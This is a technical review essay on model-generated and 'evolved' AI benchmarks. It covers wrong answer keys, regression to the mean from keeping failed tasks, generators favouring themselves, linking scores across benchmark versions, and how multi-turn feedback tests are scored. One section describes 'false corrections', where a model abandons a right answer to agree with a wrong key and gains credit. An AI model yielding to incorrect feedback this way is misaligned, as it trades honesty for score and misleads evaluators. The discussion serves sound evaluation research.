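The share of wrong answers rises further among those to which a strong model gives the lowest probability. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) looked at SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by people as positive or negative. A model with 70 billion parameters gave the official label a probability below 0.7% for 45 sentences, and 75% of those labels were wrong. Among the 136 sentences whose labels had a probability below about 5%, 67% were labelled wrongly.

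The most extreme case is in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items. On 27 of these items, every generative model disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel read the 27 and judged that 22 had the wrong key and the other five were matters of taste, so none was a sound item that was simply too hard. However, most of the 27 were questions about which of two responses was better, and some of their keys were clearly unreasonable. For a question about how to make escargot, a one-sentence summary was marked as better than a full recipe. Selecting items that a hundred models all fail is also a much stricter filter than selecting items that a target panel of two fails, so one shouldn't expect anywhere near 100% of the items in an evolved benchmark to be unsound.

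Benchmarks can inherit errors from earlier benchmarks. Land and Bikel traced one error to a calculus problem about prey dropped by a hawk, where the correct answer was 209.1 metres. Someone converted the problem to multiple choice for a second benchmark and marked 198.7 as correct, and a third benchmark copied the mistake. A system that rewrites seed tasks can pass on errors in the same way, although calculating a new answer for every evolved task reduces this risk.

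### DRBENCHER: correct sums, faulty questions

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, tried to rule out wrong keys by calculating every answer. Their generator, built at IBM, writes questions that require both web research and arithmetic. It draws on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things), and on specialist sources such as company filings. The steps are:

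1. Choose something with numerical properties, such as Mount Fuji and its height.
2. Choose a formula that uses those properties and run it to get the answer, for instance the air pressure at the summit.
3. Have a language model turn other facts from the database into clues that describe the mountain without naming it, and check the clues against Wikipedia.
4. Have the model write the question, then rerun the calculation and reject any question that is ambiguous or reveals the name or the answer.

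The system then filters questions for difficulty in two stages. The model that wrote the question, gpt-oss-120b, makes ten attempts from memory, and the system discards the question if at least half are correct. The model then makes ten more attempts with a browser, specialist tools and a Python interpreter, under the same rule. Neither stage requires the model to succeed even once, so a question that nobody could answer would pass both.

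After another filter for near-duplicates, 354 questions remained. Annotators reviewed them, the paper's first author made the final decisions, and 268 questions (76%) turned out to be valid. The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect data | 30 |
| Clues that fit more than one thing | 24 |
| Claims that the language model invented or exaggerated | 19 |
| Wrong person, place or thing identified | 9 |
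| A fact about a related thing attached to the wrong one | 4 |

For example, the database might list an organism in which a compound occurs, and the clue would be worded as if the organism produces it. Rerunning the formula couldn't catch this, because it only repeats the same calculation on the same data and doesn't test whether the clues lead a reader to those data.

The paper also reports 84% validity, which it describes as excluding outdated data, but this figure counts the 30 questions with bad data as valid. If a company has since filed new figures, a model that looks them up will get a different answer from the key and be marked wrong, so those questions are broken for scoring purposes. They matter most in finance, where counting them as errors lowers validity from 88% to 66%.

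Lee and colleagues tested six models only on the 268 questions that had passed human review. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 20% of them correctly. The broken questions that the reviewers caught therefore can't explain the low score, and they didn't limit the highest possible score to 76%.

The 20% score has a different problem, which is that the published evaluation settings list no browser or other tools, even though the questions are meant for agents that browse. Opus identified the right person, place or thing 86% of the time, and most of its failures came from remembering a number only approximately. The score therefore reflects which database entries the model has memorised more than how well it does research.

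The 76% matters more to anyone who uses the generator to make new questions, and being able to do so is one of its advantages. Without another human review, about a quarter of a new set would probably be invalid. If a model failed all the invalid questions and 80% of the valid ones, the invalid questions would account for nearly 30% of its failures.

It isn't clear how much of the 24% comes from selection, since the reviewers saw only questions that had survived the difficulty filter. Their judgements were also not very reliable. On 159 questions with two independent verdicts, the annotators agreed 76% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

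### BenchBench: which models write good questions?

Models differ in how well they write sound questions. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, measured this skill by having models write whole benchmarks. These "designer" models received summaries of existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and had to meet quotas for topic, format and difficulty. Six designers worked on every subject and two more worked on just one. Together they wrote 16,669 items. A panel of at least ten models answered the items, and automatic checks removed about 11% that seemed ambiguous, badly formatted or marked with the wrong answer, leaving 14,893.

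Harder items were removed more often. The published counts give a removal rate of 4% at the lowest of five difficulty levels and 20% at the highest. The rate was 8% for standard items and 19% for those meant to exploit models' weaknesses. This fits the idea that writers make more mistakes when they try to write difficult items. But the checks relied partly on the panel's answers, so they may also have removed some sound items because they were hard.

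Zheng and colleagues then compared each designer's removal rate, which they call "Broken%", with how well its remaining items separated strong models from weak ones. They measured this separation by correlating success on each item with success on the rest of the test. Designers with higher removal rates tended to have remaining items that separated models less well (correlation of about −0.62 across designers).

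| Designer | Broken% | Power to separate models |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 3.5 | 0.301 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 5.0 | 0.205 |
| deepseek-chat | 7.8 | 0.213 |
| llama-4-maverick | 10.9 | 0.241 |
| doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 12.6 | 0.209 |
| qwen3-next-80b | 14.1 | 0.189 |

The researchers conclude that many question sets look hard because they are invalid or ambiguous. That is plausible, but the correlation rests on only six designers and comes mostly from gpt-5-mini. Without that model, it falls to about −0.15.

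Two human raters also checked a sample of 150 items for fatal flaws. Both completed their ratings for 146, and at least one rater marked five of these (3.4%) as fatally flawed. The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, mainly because neither found a fatal flaw in nearly all of them, and alpha was only 0.32. The figures imply that they disagreed on four items, so both saw a fatal flaw in just one of the five. The broken share is probably low, but we can't tell from this audit whether it is 1% or 5%. The result also doesn't carry over to benchmarks that keep only the items a panel failed, because these designers didn't select items that way.

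### Catching broken tasks

**Independent solvers.** If several solvers reach the intended answer from the statement alone, the wording probably matches the answer key. A weak version of this check keeps a task only if at least one solver succeeds, which DRBENCHER's filter doesn't require. But solvers can share a misreading. Vendrow and colleagues note that their error count is a lower limit, because every model might interpret an ambiguous question the same way the key does. Requiring a success also excludes sound tasks that no solver can complete, which may be the ones a benchmark for the strongest models needs.

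Running code is the best defence against broken tasks where it applies. In the example at the start of this section, selection multiplied the odds of a broken task by nine. If a check removed 90% of the broken tasks before selection, only five would be left among the candidates. About 4.5 of those would join the 95 sound tasks in the benchmark, making 4.5% of it broken, slightly less than the share among the original candidates. Executable checks can therefore keep the broken share low even under harsh selection. *BenchEvolver*'s best validity figure of 97.7% suggests that this happens in practice, though the figure comes from a judge model.

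A code check's value depends on what it tests, though. *BenchEvolver*'s cross-check tests the answer against the statement, while DRBENCHER only reruns its own formula. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a check against current data, a database search for other things that fit the clues, and a judge from a different model family. Together, these would target most of the errors their reviewers found.

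**Expert review.** People can judge tasks that have no code to run, but it takes time. In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) generated 2,200 questions that require matching photographs, floor plans and other drawings of the same building. They kept the 1,013 that at most two of four screening models got right, and two researchers reviewed each one. The final benchmark includes 40% of the questions that two models got right, 30% of those that one got right, and 22% (33 of 147) of those that all four missed.

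These aren't pure validity rates, because the researchers also balanced the types of question. They knew roughly how many models had failed each question, which may have influenced them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if broken questions are concentrated among the harder ones. The results also show that review can leave a usable test, since every remaining question was answered correctly by at least one of the 25 models in the final evaluation.

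Some faults show up only when a reviewer reads the models' answers as well as the question and the answer key. For example, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a grader that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

**Models as reviewers.** Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions with sample answers, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. Most of the faults were in the grader, and such faults may be easier to spot than a subtle error in an advanced problem. *DatBench* (2026) used a model to judge image questions that every tested model had failed. It discarded 42% of the questions on spatial reasoning, but under 1% in some other categories. Its developers accept that they may have discarded some valid questions that were just too difficult. A developer with plenty of questions can accept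 that loss, but it works against the purpose of making a benchmark harder.

**Item statistics.** On a sound question, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. If they do worse, someone should look at the key. Land and Bikel base their audit on a standard formula from educational testing, which gives the chance that a model's answer matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the version with d = 0 fits better, stronger models tend to match the key less often, and the question goes on a list for review.

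Of the 874 items on the list, 81% had the wrong answer key or were matters of taste, compared with 3% of the items not on it. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had the wrong key. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against the key. Land and Bikel also reviewed the stronger cases by hand and thought GPT-5.4 had sometimes been too lenient towards the key.

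Truong and colleagues used a simpler signal, which was whether models that got one question right also tended to get the others right. They gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The rate was lower on the others, and on GSM8K no single statistic found all the questions already known to be bad. Such errors can greatly affect rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after an earlier team cleaned up the benchmark.

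These methods have impressive hit rates, but they are hard to use on a new evolved benchmark. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, while a target panel may have only two. When Land and Bikel went from 114 models to seven, the share of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%. The methods also can't help with a task that every model fails, because the statistics need some variation in the answers.

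Statistical checks for wrong answer keys can also flag hard questions that are sound. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions, which they treated as false alarms because experts had written and checked the test. Weaker models seemed to guess on these questions, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key produces the same statistical pattern, so a flag should lead to a review rather than automatic removal.

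### When the correction is wrong

Broken tasks lower first-attempt scores, and they can also produce false gains when models receive feedback. In one GSM8K problem from Land and Bikel's audit, Sasha scores 14 points in the first basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer, which is 10. In the second game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first, which is 4. Sasha's total is 18, but the answer key lists 14.

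Suppose a model correctly answers 18, but the answer key is wrong and the feedback gives the total as 14. If the model explains why the total is 18 and keeps its answer, it fails again. If it changes its answer to 14, the grader records a successful revision. This is a false correction, in which the model gains a point by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. It can happen even when the feedback doesn't include the key. If there are four options and the right answer keeps being marked wrong, a model that follows the feedback will eventually abandon that answer and may choose the one in the key.

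The effect could be large on a benchmark like the invented one above, with 95 sound tasks and 45 broken ones. Suppose two models fail all 140 at first, although their answers to the broken tasks are correct. With feedback, both repair 19 of the sound tasks. One model keeps its correct answers on the broken tasks, so its score rises by 14 points. The other accepts 36 false corrections, so its score rises by 39. The second model would appear nearly three times as good at using feedback, although the only difference is that it is more willing to accept false corrections.

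A gain on a broken task isn't always a false correction, because changing the answer is reasonable if the feedback clears up an ambiguous task statement. But as with the unstated function name in SWE-bench Verified, the gain isn't evidence that the model found and fixed its own error.

The audits didn't let models revise their answers, so they don't measure how common false corrections are. But Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark. A tester could use the same idea in a feedback variant by including some tasks with keys known to be wrong and counting how often each model switches to the wrong answers.

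## How does choosing tasks that models failed affect later scores?

Even if an evolved benchmark contained no broken tasks, its scores could still be misleading, because a model sometimes fails a task by chance and a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 50% on each of 800 tasks and 5% on each of another 200, where the true pass rate is the share of attempts it would pass in a long series. A developer lets the model attempt all 1,000 tasks four times each and keeps only the tasks it fails every time.

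The model has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) of failing a 50% task four times, so about 50 of the 800 remain. It has an 81.5% chance (0.95⁴) of failing a 5% task four times, so about 163 of the 200 remain. The model's measured pass rate on these roughly 213 tasks is 0%, but on its next attempt it should solve about 25 of the 50 easier tasks and eight of the 163 harder ones, which is 33 out of 213, or 16%.

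This rebound is called regression to the mean. Some tasks entered the benchmark partly because the model was unlucky on them, and that bad luck doesn't carry over to new attempts. The selected tasks are harder, since the model's true average is 16% on them and 41% on the full pool, but the recorded 0% exaggerates the difference.

If p is the true pass rate on a task and the developer requires k failures out of k, the expected pass rate on the next attempt is

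E[p(1 − p)ᵏ] / E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

where E is the average over the pool. For the same 1,000 tasks:

| Failures required | Tasks kept | Measured pass rate | Expected on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 590 | 0% | 36% |
| 2 of 2 | 381 | 0% | 29% |
| 4 of 4 | 213 | 0% | 16% |
| 8 of 8 | 136 | 0% | 6% |

More attempts shrink the rebound, but they cost money. The rebound also depends on how many tasks a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If there were none, there would be no rebound. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), a paper on a system for improving AI agents, reports that with three attempts per task, 7% to 21% of tasks on a spreadsheet benchmark had mixed results, as did 16% to 53% on a benchmark of banking tasks. It also reports that 37 of 45 other systems of this type ran each task only once, so their records can't be used to tell consistent failures from unlucky ones.

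*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar pattern in comparisons of language models within the Llama and Qwen families. Items that started with low accuracy mostly improved, and items that started with high accuracy mostly got worse. Regression to the mean is not the only cause, because an item near 0% has little room to fall, and some subjects improved in one family but declined in the other.

Suppose a tester gives a model completely useless feedback on the 213 tasks and takes the first-turn score from the old records. The share of tasks solved would still rise from 0% to 16% after one revision, 25% after two and 31% after three, as if the model were learning steadily from the feedback.

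Testers can correct for this selection effect by measuring the first attempt again after choosing the tasks. The starting score is then 16% instead of 0%, so the gain no longer includes that difference. The rest of the rise comes from extra attempts, which need a separate control. The tester has to keep all 213 tasks after the new measurement. Dropping the 33 that the model now solves would be another round of selection, and the score on the remaining 180 would still appear to rise from 0% to about 11%.

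Many feedback tests have the model make a fresh first attempt anyway, because it needs an answer to revise. The risk is greatest when a test starts from stored failures to save money. Ordinary leaderboards can have the same problem. *ActuBench* (2026), a set of model-written questions for actuaries, generated 200 multiple-choice items and kept the 100 on which the evaluated models together scored lowest. Unless the models answer those 100 again, their scores will be somewhat too low. The bias is probably small here, because averaging over several models removes much of the luck and half of the items were kept.

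*BenchEvolver* selects seed problems that the panel solved and evolved problems that it failed. If the panel's scores come from the same attempts used for selection, the seed scores are too high and the evolved scores are too low, so the drop between them looks bigger than it is.

### Difficulty that depends on the panel

Retesting a model on the tasks it failed removes the effect of luck in the first test, but not the effect of the model's stable weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve 700 of 1,000 tasks, and both fail 150 of the same tasks. If a developer keeps only A's 300 failures, A scores 0% every time on the resulting benchmark and B scores 50%, even though both scored 70% on the original pool.

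The best experiment on this is from 2021. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language datasets against each of 18 "adversary" models. They trained many small classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. On one of the datasets, MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

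The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this was probably noise, since the filtered scores were so close that a few answers could move a model several places. But models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary did especially badly. None rose, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which had no room to fall. Luck on individual answers can't explain these drops, because the researchers trained the evaluated models separately from the ones that did the filtering.

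Phang and colleagues found something similar in ANLI, for which people wrote examples to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in two of the three rounds, scored markedly below chance on those rounds. General difficulty should lower a model's score no further than chance. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the target model's score to measure difficulty. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models, but the advice still seems right.

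Model-based filtering has since become common. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) list well-known benchmarks that use some form of it, including MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They started their own benchmark with about 68,000 questions from Korean exams and removed every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466. A harder subset contains the 627 questions that three further models all got wrong. They describe this subset as a stress test relative to those three models, not as a neutral measure of difficulty. One of the three was GPT-5-nano, and the larger GPT-5 scored 31% on the subset, compared with 52% for Gemini 3 Pro. The family connection doesn't necessarily explain GPT-5's low score, because Gemini 3 Pro came first even though two older Gemini models had helped to filter the full benchmark.

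The results of *BenchEvolver* are also mixed. The paper left Claude models out of the panel because they scored slightly lower and including them might have steered the search towards failures specific to Claude. The GPT and Gemini models in the panel might likewise have steered it towards their own failures. On the hard problems, though, the average drop from seeds to evolved tasks was almost the same for models inside the panel (42 points) as for those outside it (41). The ranking did change, mainly because Qwen 3.7 Max rose from last on the seeds to second on the evolved tasks. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.45 with Qwen and 0.93 without it.

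### Generators that favour themselves

The model that writes the tasks can also affect scores, possibly in the opposite direction. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a translation benchmark. Each model wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. Each model ranked itself first when it also graded the benchmark it had written.

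To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the researchers replaced the model's grades with those of an independent scoring program. The bias shrank but kept the same direction. Averaged over four languages, Claude's ranking of itself was 0.55 places better than its ranking on the other two benchmarks, and this advantage fell to 0.09 with the independent grader. For GPT-4.1, it fell only from 0.29 to 0.24. Xu and colleagues think models write in narrow, recognisable styles in languages they handle poorly, and then translate their own style more easily. Gemini's texts were often so repetitive that they hardly counted as language, yet Gemini translated them better than its rivals did. The effect is probably much weaker for Python, where models have plenty of training data.

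A model that both writes tasks and serves on the panel may write tasks that suit it, which would raise its score, but the system keeps only the tasks that the model fails, which would lower that score. In the scientific data tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored far lower on its own tasks than on those by GPT-5.6 Sol, so selection seems to have had the larger effect there.

### Do generated tests keep the ranking of models?

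For many purposes, an evolved benchmark's added difficulty wouldn't matter as long as the better models still scored highest. The literature review in *SHELF* (2026) mentions one study in which model-written tests based on real documents reproduced the rankings from human-made tests, and another in which model-written reading tests were valid but easier than the originals.

To test the ranking question directly, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, gave an AI agent 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The agent saw the scores and work records of seven "visible" models. It wrote about 50 new tasks and a grader, ran the visible models on the tasks, and revised both tasks and grader until the ranking was close to the original benchmark's. The researchers then collected new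 answers from these seven models and from three held-out models the agent had never seen. Their main measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the new benchmark puts in the same order as the original.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified did worst on the held-out models. It correctly ordered 70% of the visible pairs, but only 3 of the 22 pairs (14%) with at least one held-out model, much worse than chance. There were only three held-out models, so a few misleading scores could have caused most of these errors.

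This is also the most extreme of ten results, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. Averaged over all ten benchmarks, accuracy was 56% on visible pairs and 51% on held-out pairs, and in five of the ten it was higher on the held-out pairs. The more general problem is that these benchmarks barely preserved the ranking even of the models used to build them.

While building its substitute for SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its grading signals and reached 75% accuracy on the visible pairs. The benchmark it submitted got only 55% when the models answered again, which shows why the new answers were necessary. The agent had searched for a high score on a small, noisy sample, so its accuracy regressed to the mean, as in the earlier cases, though here the measure was a ranking rather than a pass rate.

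### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

People can also use a model's failures to choose training data. In a dynamic benchmark, they collect examples that the current model gets wrong, train a new model with them, and repeat. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether this process keeps producing better models.

Their basic design alternates between training and data collection. It assumes a fixed population of examples that matter, and a perfect classifier that would label all of them correctly. In each round:

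1. Developers train a classifier on the current data, with an error rate of at most ε on those data.
2. Annotators find all the examples in the full population that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The next dataset is an equal mixture of the original data and the errors from every round so far.

The final answer for each example is a majority vote of all the classifiers. If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough for a perfect vote, because no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake and at most one of the three would be wrong about any example.

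With imperfect training, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε², provided the original data resemble the full population. Suppose they match it exactly. The first classifier errs on at most a share ε of all examples. The second classifier errs on at most a share ε of the second dataset, half of which consists of the first classifier's errors, so it gets at most a share 2ε of those errors wrong. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of all examples. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which is at most 11ε² of all examples, or about 0.1% if ε is 1%.

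Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can stay at or above ε²/8 however many rounds are run. As errors from more rounds are added to the mixture, each round's share shrinks, so a new classifier can misclassify one round's errors again and still do well overall. This is a worst-case result, so progress can stall after three rounds but doesn't have to.

The researchers therefore ran simulations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so that zero error was possible in principle. The vote did not reach zero error on either dataset, however long the process ran.

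If a share δ of the training examples has random labels, and δ is larger than ε, those examples will make up a substantial part of the later datasets. Broken tasks accumulate in a benchmark in a similar way.

Their second design is hierarchical and complicated to run. Organisers run the three-round process three times, for nine rounds in total. Each run produces a majority vote, and the errors of that vote go into the starting data for the next run. The final classifier is a majority vote of the three votes. Its error is on the order of ε³, so ignoring constants, an ε of 1% would leave about one error in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The researchers prove that this design can't guarantee an error of ε⁴, which would result if each layer squared the error of the one below.

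Little of this applies directly to tasks evolved by language models. Developers don't usually retrain the tested models between rounds or take a majority vote of successive models. A generator finds only some of a model's failures, and its harder tasks may lie outside the population the seeds came from. So the theory gives no reason to think an evolved benchmark stops being useful after its third version.

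The theory is more relevant when developers train on the evolved tasks. *BenchEvolver* did this for one round with gpt-oss-20b and proposes repeating it, with each improved model writing the next set of tasks. The theory suggests keeping older tasks in the training mixture, checking for forgotten skills and being strict about labels, although its exact bounds probably wouldn't hold.

### Comparing scores across versions

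Suppose an old model scored 70% on version 1 of a benchmark and a new model scores 60% on version 2. The new model could be better or worse. We can only tell which if something stays the same between the two results.

One option is to include some unchanged tasks, called anchor tasks, in both versions. Another is to run the old model on version 2, if that model is still available. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this is much easier with language models than with people, who can rarely sit every version of an exam.

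Item response theory turns such overlaps into a common scale. Its simplest form keeps only the ability θ and the difficulty b from the formula that Land and Bikel used to find wrong keys. The chance of success is then

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a rough comparison, we can give each version a single difficulty. Say the old model scores 70% on version 1 and 40% on version 2, and the new model scores 60% on version 2. The old model's scores correspond to θ − b = 0.85 and −0.41, so version 2 is harder by about 1.25 units. The new model's score corresponds to 0.41, which puts it 0.81 units above the old model. The new model should therefore score σ(0.85 + 0.81), or about 84%, on version 1, although its 60% on version 2 is lower than the old model's 70% on version 1.

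In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a similar formula with an extra slope for each benchmark. They note that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so they had to choose a zero point and used the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. If two versions of a benchmark share no tasks and no models, each has its own arbitrary zero point, and collecting more data on each version separately cannot put them on the same scale.

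Selection can also distort the link between the two versions. Suppose the old model was on the panel for version 2 and its 40% comes from the attempts used to choose the tasks. If it scores 50% when it tries again, the difference in difficulty is only 0.85 units, and the new model's expected score on version 1 drops from 84% to 78%. Nearly half of the new model's apparent 14-point improvement came from the old model's bad luck on the attempts used for selection. It is safer to link the versions with a model that was never on the panel.

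Anchor tasks have similar weaknesses. The original problems in LiveCodeBench-Plus could serve as anchors, but its developers chose them partly for their low pass rates, so any comparison should use new attempts on both sides. Anchors can also leak into training data, which would make new models look better than they are. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has a useful method for choosing anchors. It compared translations of the same test, used the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors, and then checked which other items had become unusually hard or easy. One could do the same with successive versions of a benchmark.

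The calculation above also assumes that moving to version 2 shifts every model's score by the same amount. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this assumption using seven models with results on two versions of a measure from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. On a logarithmic scale, a one-unit difference between models in the old version became about 1.2 units in the new one, so a constant shift doesn't fit well. But a check with seven models can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared models, far more than the two on a typical *BenchEvolver* panel.

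If the model and the task set both change and nothing links them, a difference in scores can't be divided into a change in ability and a change in difficulty. The same is true of gains from feedback. If feedback raises one model's score from 70% to 80% on version 1 and another's from 30% to 55% on version 2, the second model gains more, but it also started with more than twice the share of tasks left to solve. These four numbers aren't enough to tell which model uses feedback better.

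## How does a multi-turn feedback test work, and how is it scored?

A feedback test runs the same short loop on every task. Seemingly minor details of the loop can change the same model's score by tens of points.

1. **Attempt.** The model receives the task and submits an answer.
2. **Grade.** A grader marks the answer. The harness records the mark, whether or not the model ever sees it.
3. **Produce feedback.** A program, a person or another model writes a message about the answer. In some designs the message is the same every time.
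4. **Revise.** The model receives the message, usually with some of the earlier conversation, and submits a complete new answer.
5. **Stop or repeat.** The harness returns to grading until the answer passes, the model declares itself finished, or the test runs out of turns or tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write).

### What the feedback tells the model

The messages below are ordered roughly from least to most informative. They are all about the function from the first section, which should find the second-largest distinct value in a list but returns 5 for [5, 5, 3].

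| What the model learns | Sample message |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Revise your program if you think it needs it." |
| Right or wrong | "Your program is wrong." |
| A score | "Your program passed 17 of 20 tests." |
| A failing test | "For [5, 5, 3] the expected output is 3, but your program returned 5." |
| A diagnosis | "Your program counts the two fives as different values." |
| Unmet criteria | "Not met: the program must ignore repeated values." |
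| A hint from someone who has the solution | "Turn the list into a set before sorting, as the reference program does." |

As in RefineBench, the model receives a neutral request in self-refinement and a list of unmet criteria in guided refinement. A placebo notice returns the failed program with the message "Your program is wrong", which indicates that there is a mistake but not how to fix it.

Which kinds of feedback reveal the most depends on the task. "Wrong" reveals the answer to a true-or-false question and rules out one option in a multiple-choice question, but it is almost useless for a law essay.

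A test harness can also easily give the model information by accident. If it sends the neutral request in the top row only after failed answers, a model that has learned this pattern can infer that its answer was wrong. A clean test of self-refinement has to send the same request after correct answers too.

The wording of a message doesn't show whether its writer had access to the solution. A model without the solution could write the diagnosis in the table by studying the code, though it might get the diagnosis wrong. The same sentence is privileged feedback if the writer can see the answer, the reference solution or the grading criteria. If a paper mentions only "natural-language feedback", readers can't tell whether the feedback was privileged.

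### An interviewer for existing benchmarks

MINT, an early multi-turn feedback benchmark from 2023, simulates a user who comments on a model's work while the model uses tools. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general system in which one model (the interviewer) questions another (the interviewee).

Before the interview, the interviewer rewrites questions from an existing benchmark so that memorised answers are less useful. All interviewees get the same rewritten questions. The interviewer then marks each answer and sends feedback if it finds an error in the reasoning or the result. It is prompted to help the interviewee recognise the mistake without giving the correct answer directly, so most of this feedback should fall around the "diagnosis" row in the table.

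The interviewer then asks follow-up questions, such as "How did you determine Jasmine's rate of water consumption per mile?" These have a separate score, which the researchers split by whether the interviewee had solved the original question. The purpose is to find out why a model failed or what it left out, not to rank models. At the end, the system writes a report with the scores, typical errors and a summary of the model's behaviour.

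Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to interview six models, including GPT-4o itself. The questions included 500 from MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o scored 44.4% on its first answers, 56.6% after one round of feedback and 63.6% after two.

GPT-4o gained 19 points over its first interview answers after two rounds of feedback. The gain would seem to be only eight points if measured from the 55.3% it scored in an ordinary test with one answer per question, but that is the wrong baseline. The interview used rewritten questions and marked the reasoning as well as the result, so a model could lose credit despite a correct final answer.

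GPT-4o was about 90% accurate as an interviewer, the best of the models tested. At that rate, a test with hundreds of questions could still include a lot of bad feedback.

### Hints from a model with the solution

In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues gave their interviewer a reference solution. They used the 55 tasks in DevAI, a benchmark of small machine-learning projects. Each task has a list of requirements and a graph of the dependencies between them.

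In one task, the model has to build a system that classifies the sentiment of tweets:

| Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| R0: load the dataset | Nothing |
| R1: clean the text | R0 |
| R2: turn the words into numerical vectors | R0, R1 |
| R3: train a classifier | R0, R1, R2 |
| R4: save its accuracy to a file | R1, R2, R3 |

A requirement earns credit only if the program also meets everything it directly depends on. For a task with m requirements, the score is

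S = (1/m) × Σⱼ g(rⱼ) × I(rⱼ)

where g(rⱼ) is 1 if the program meets requirement rⱼ, and I(rⱼ) is 1 if it meets all of that requirement's prerequisites. Otherwise they are 0.

This rule can make one repair look very large. Suppose a program meets four of the five requirements and misses only R1, cleaning the text. R2, R3 and R4 all depend on R1, so only R0 earns credit and the score is 20%. If a hint leads the model to add the cleaning step, the score rises to 100%, whereas a plain count of requirements would have risen from 80% to 100%. The rule makes sense for measuring how much of a project works, but not for measuring how much the model learned from the hint.

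On each turn, the harness runs the program in a sandbox. The interviewer reads the output and any error messages, compares the program with the requirements and the reference solution, and writes hints about what is missing. The loop ends at the turn limit, or earlier if the interviewer judges that the program meets every requirement.

The instructions call for minimal hints, but the hints were fairly detailed. In one published example, o3-mini failed to load a set of Amazon reviews properly. The hint named the file to change, the function to call, the exact dataset and the configuration to use, "as shown in the reference solution". All the models improved most on requirements involving datasets and the software environment, where this sort of hint is most useful.

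With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, the average scores were approximately:

| Interviewee | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 56% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 51% | 59% |

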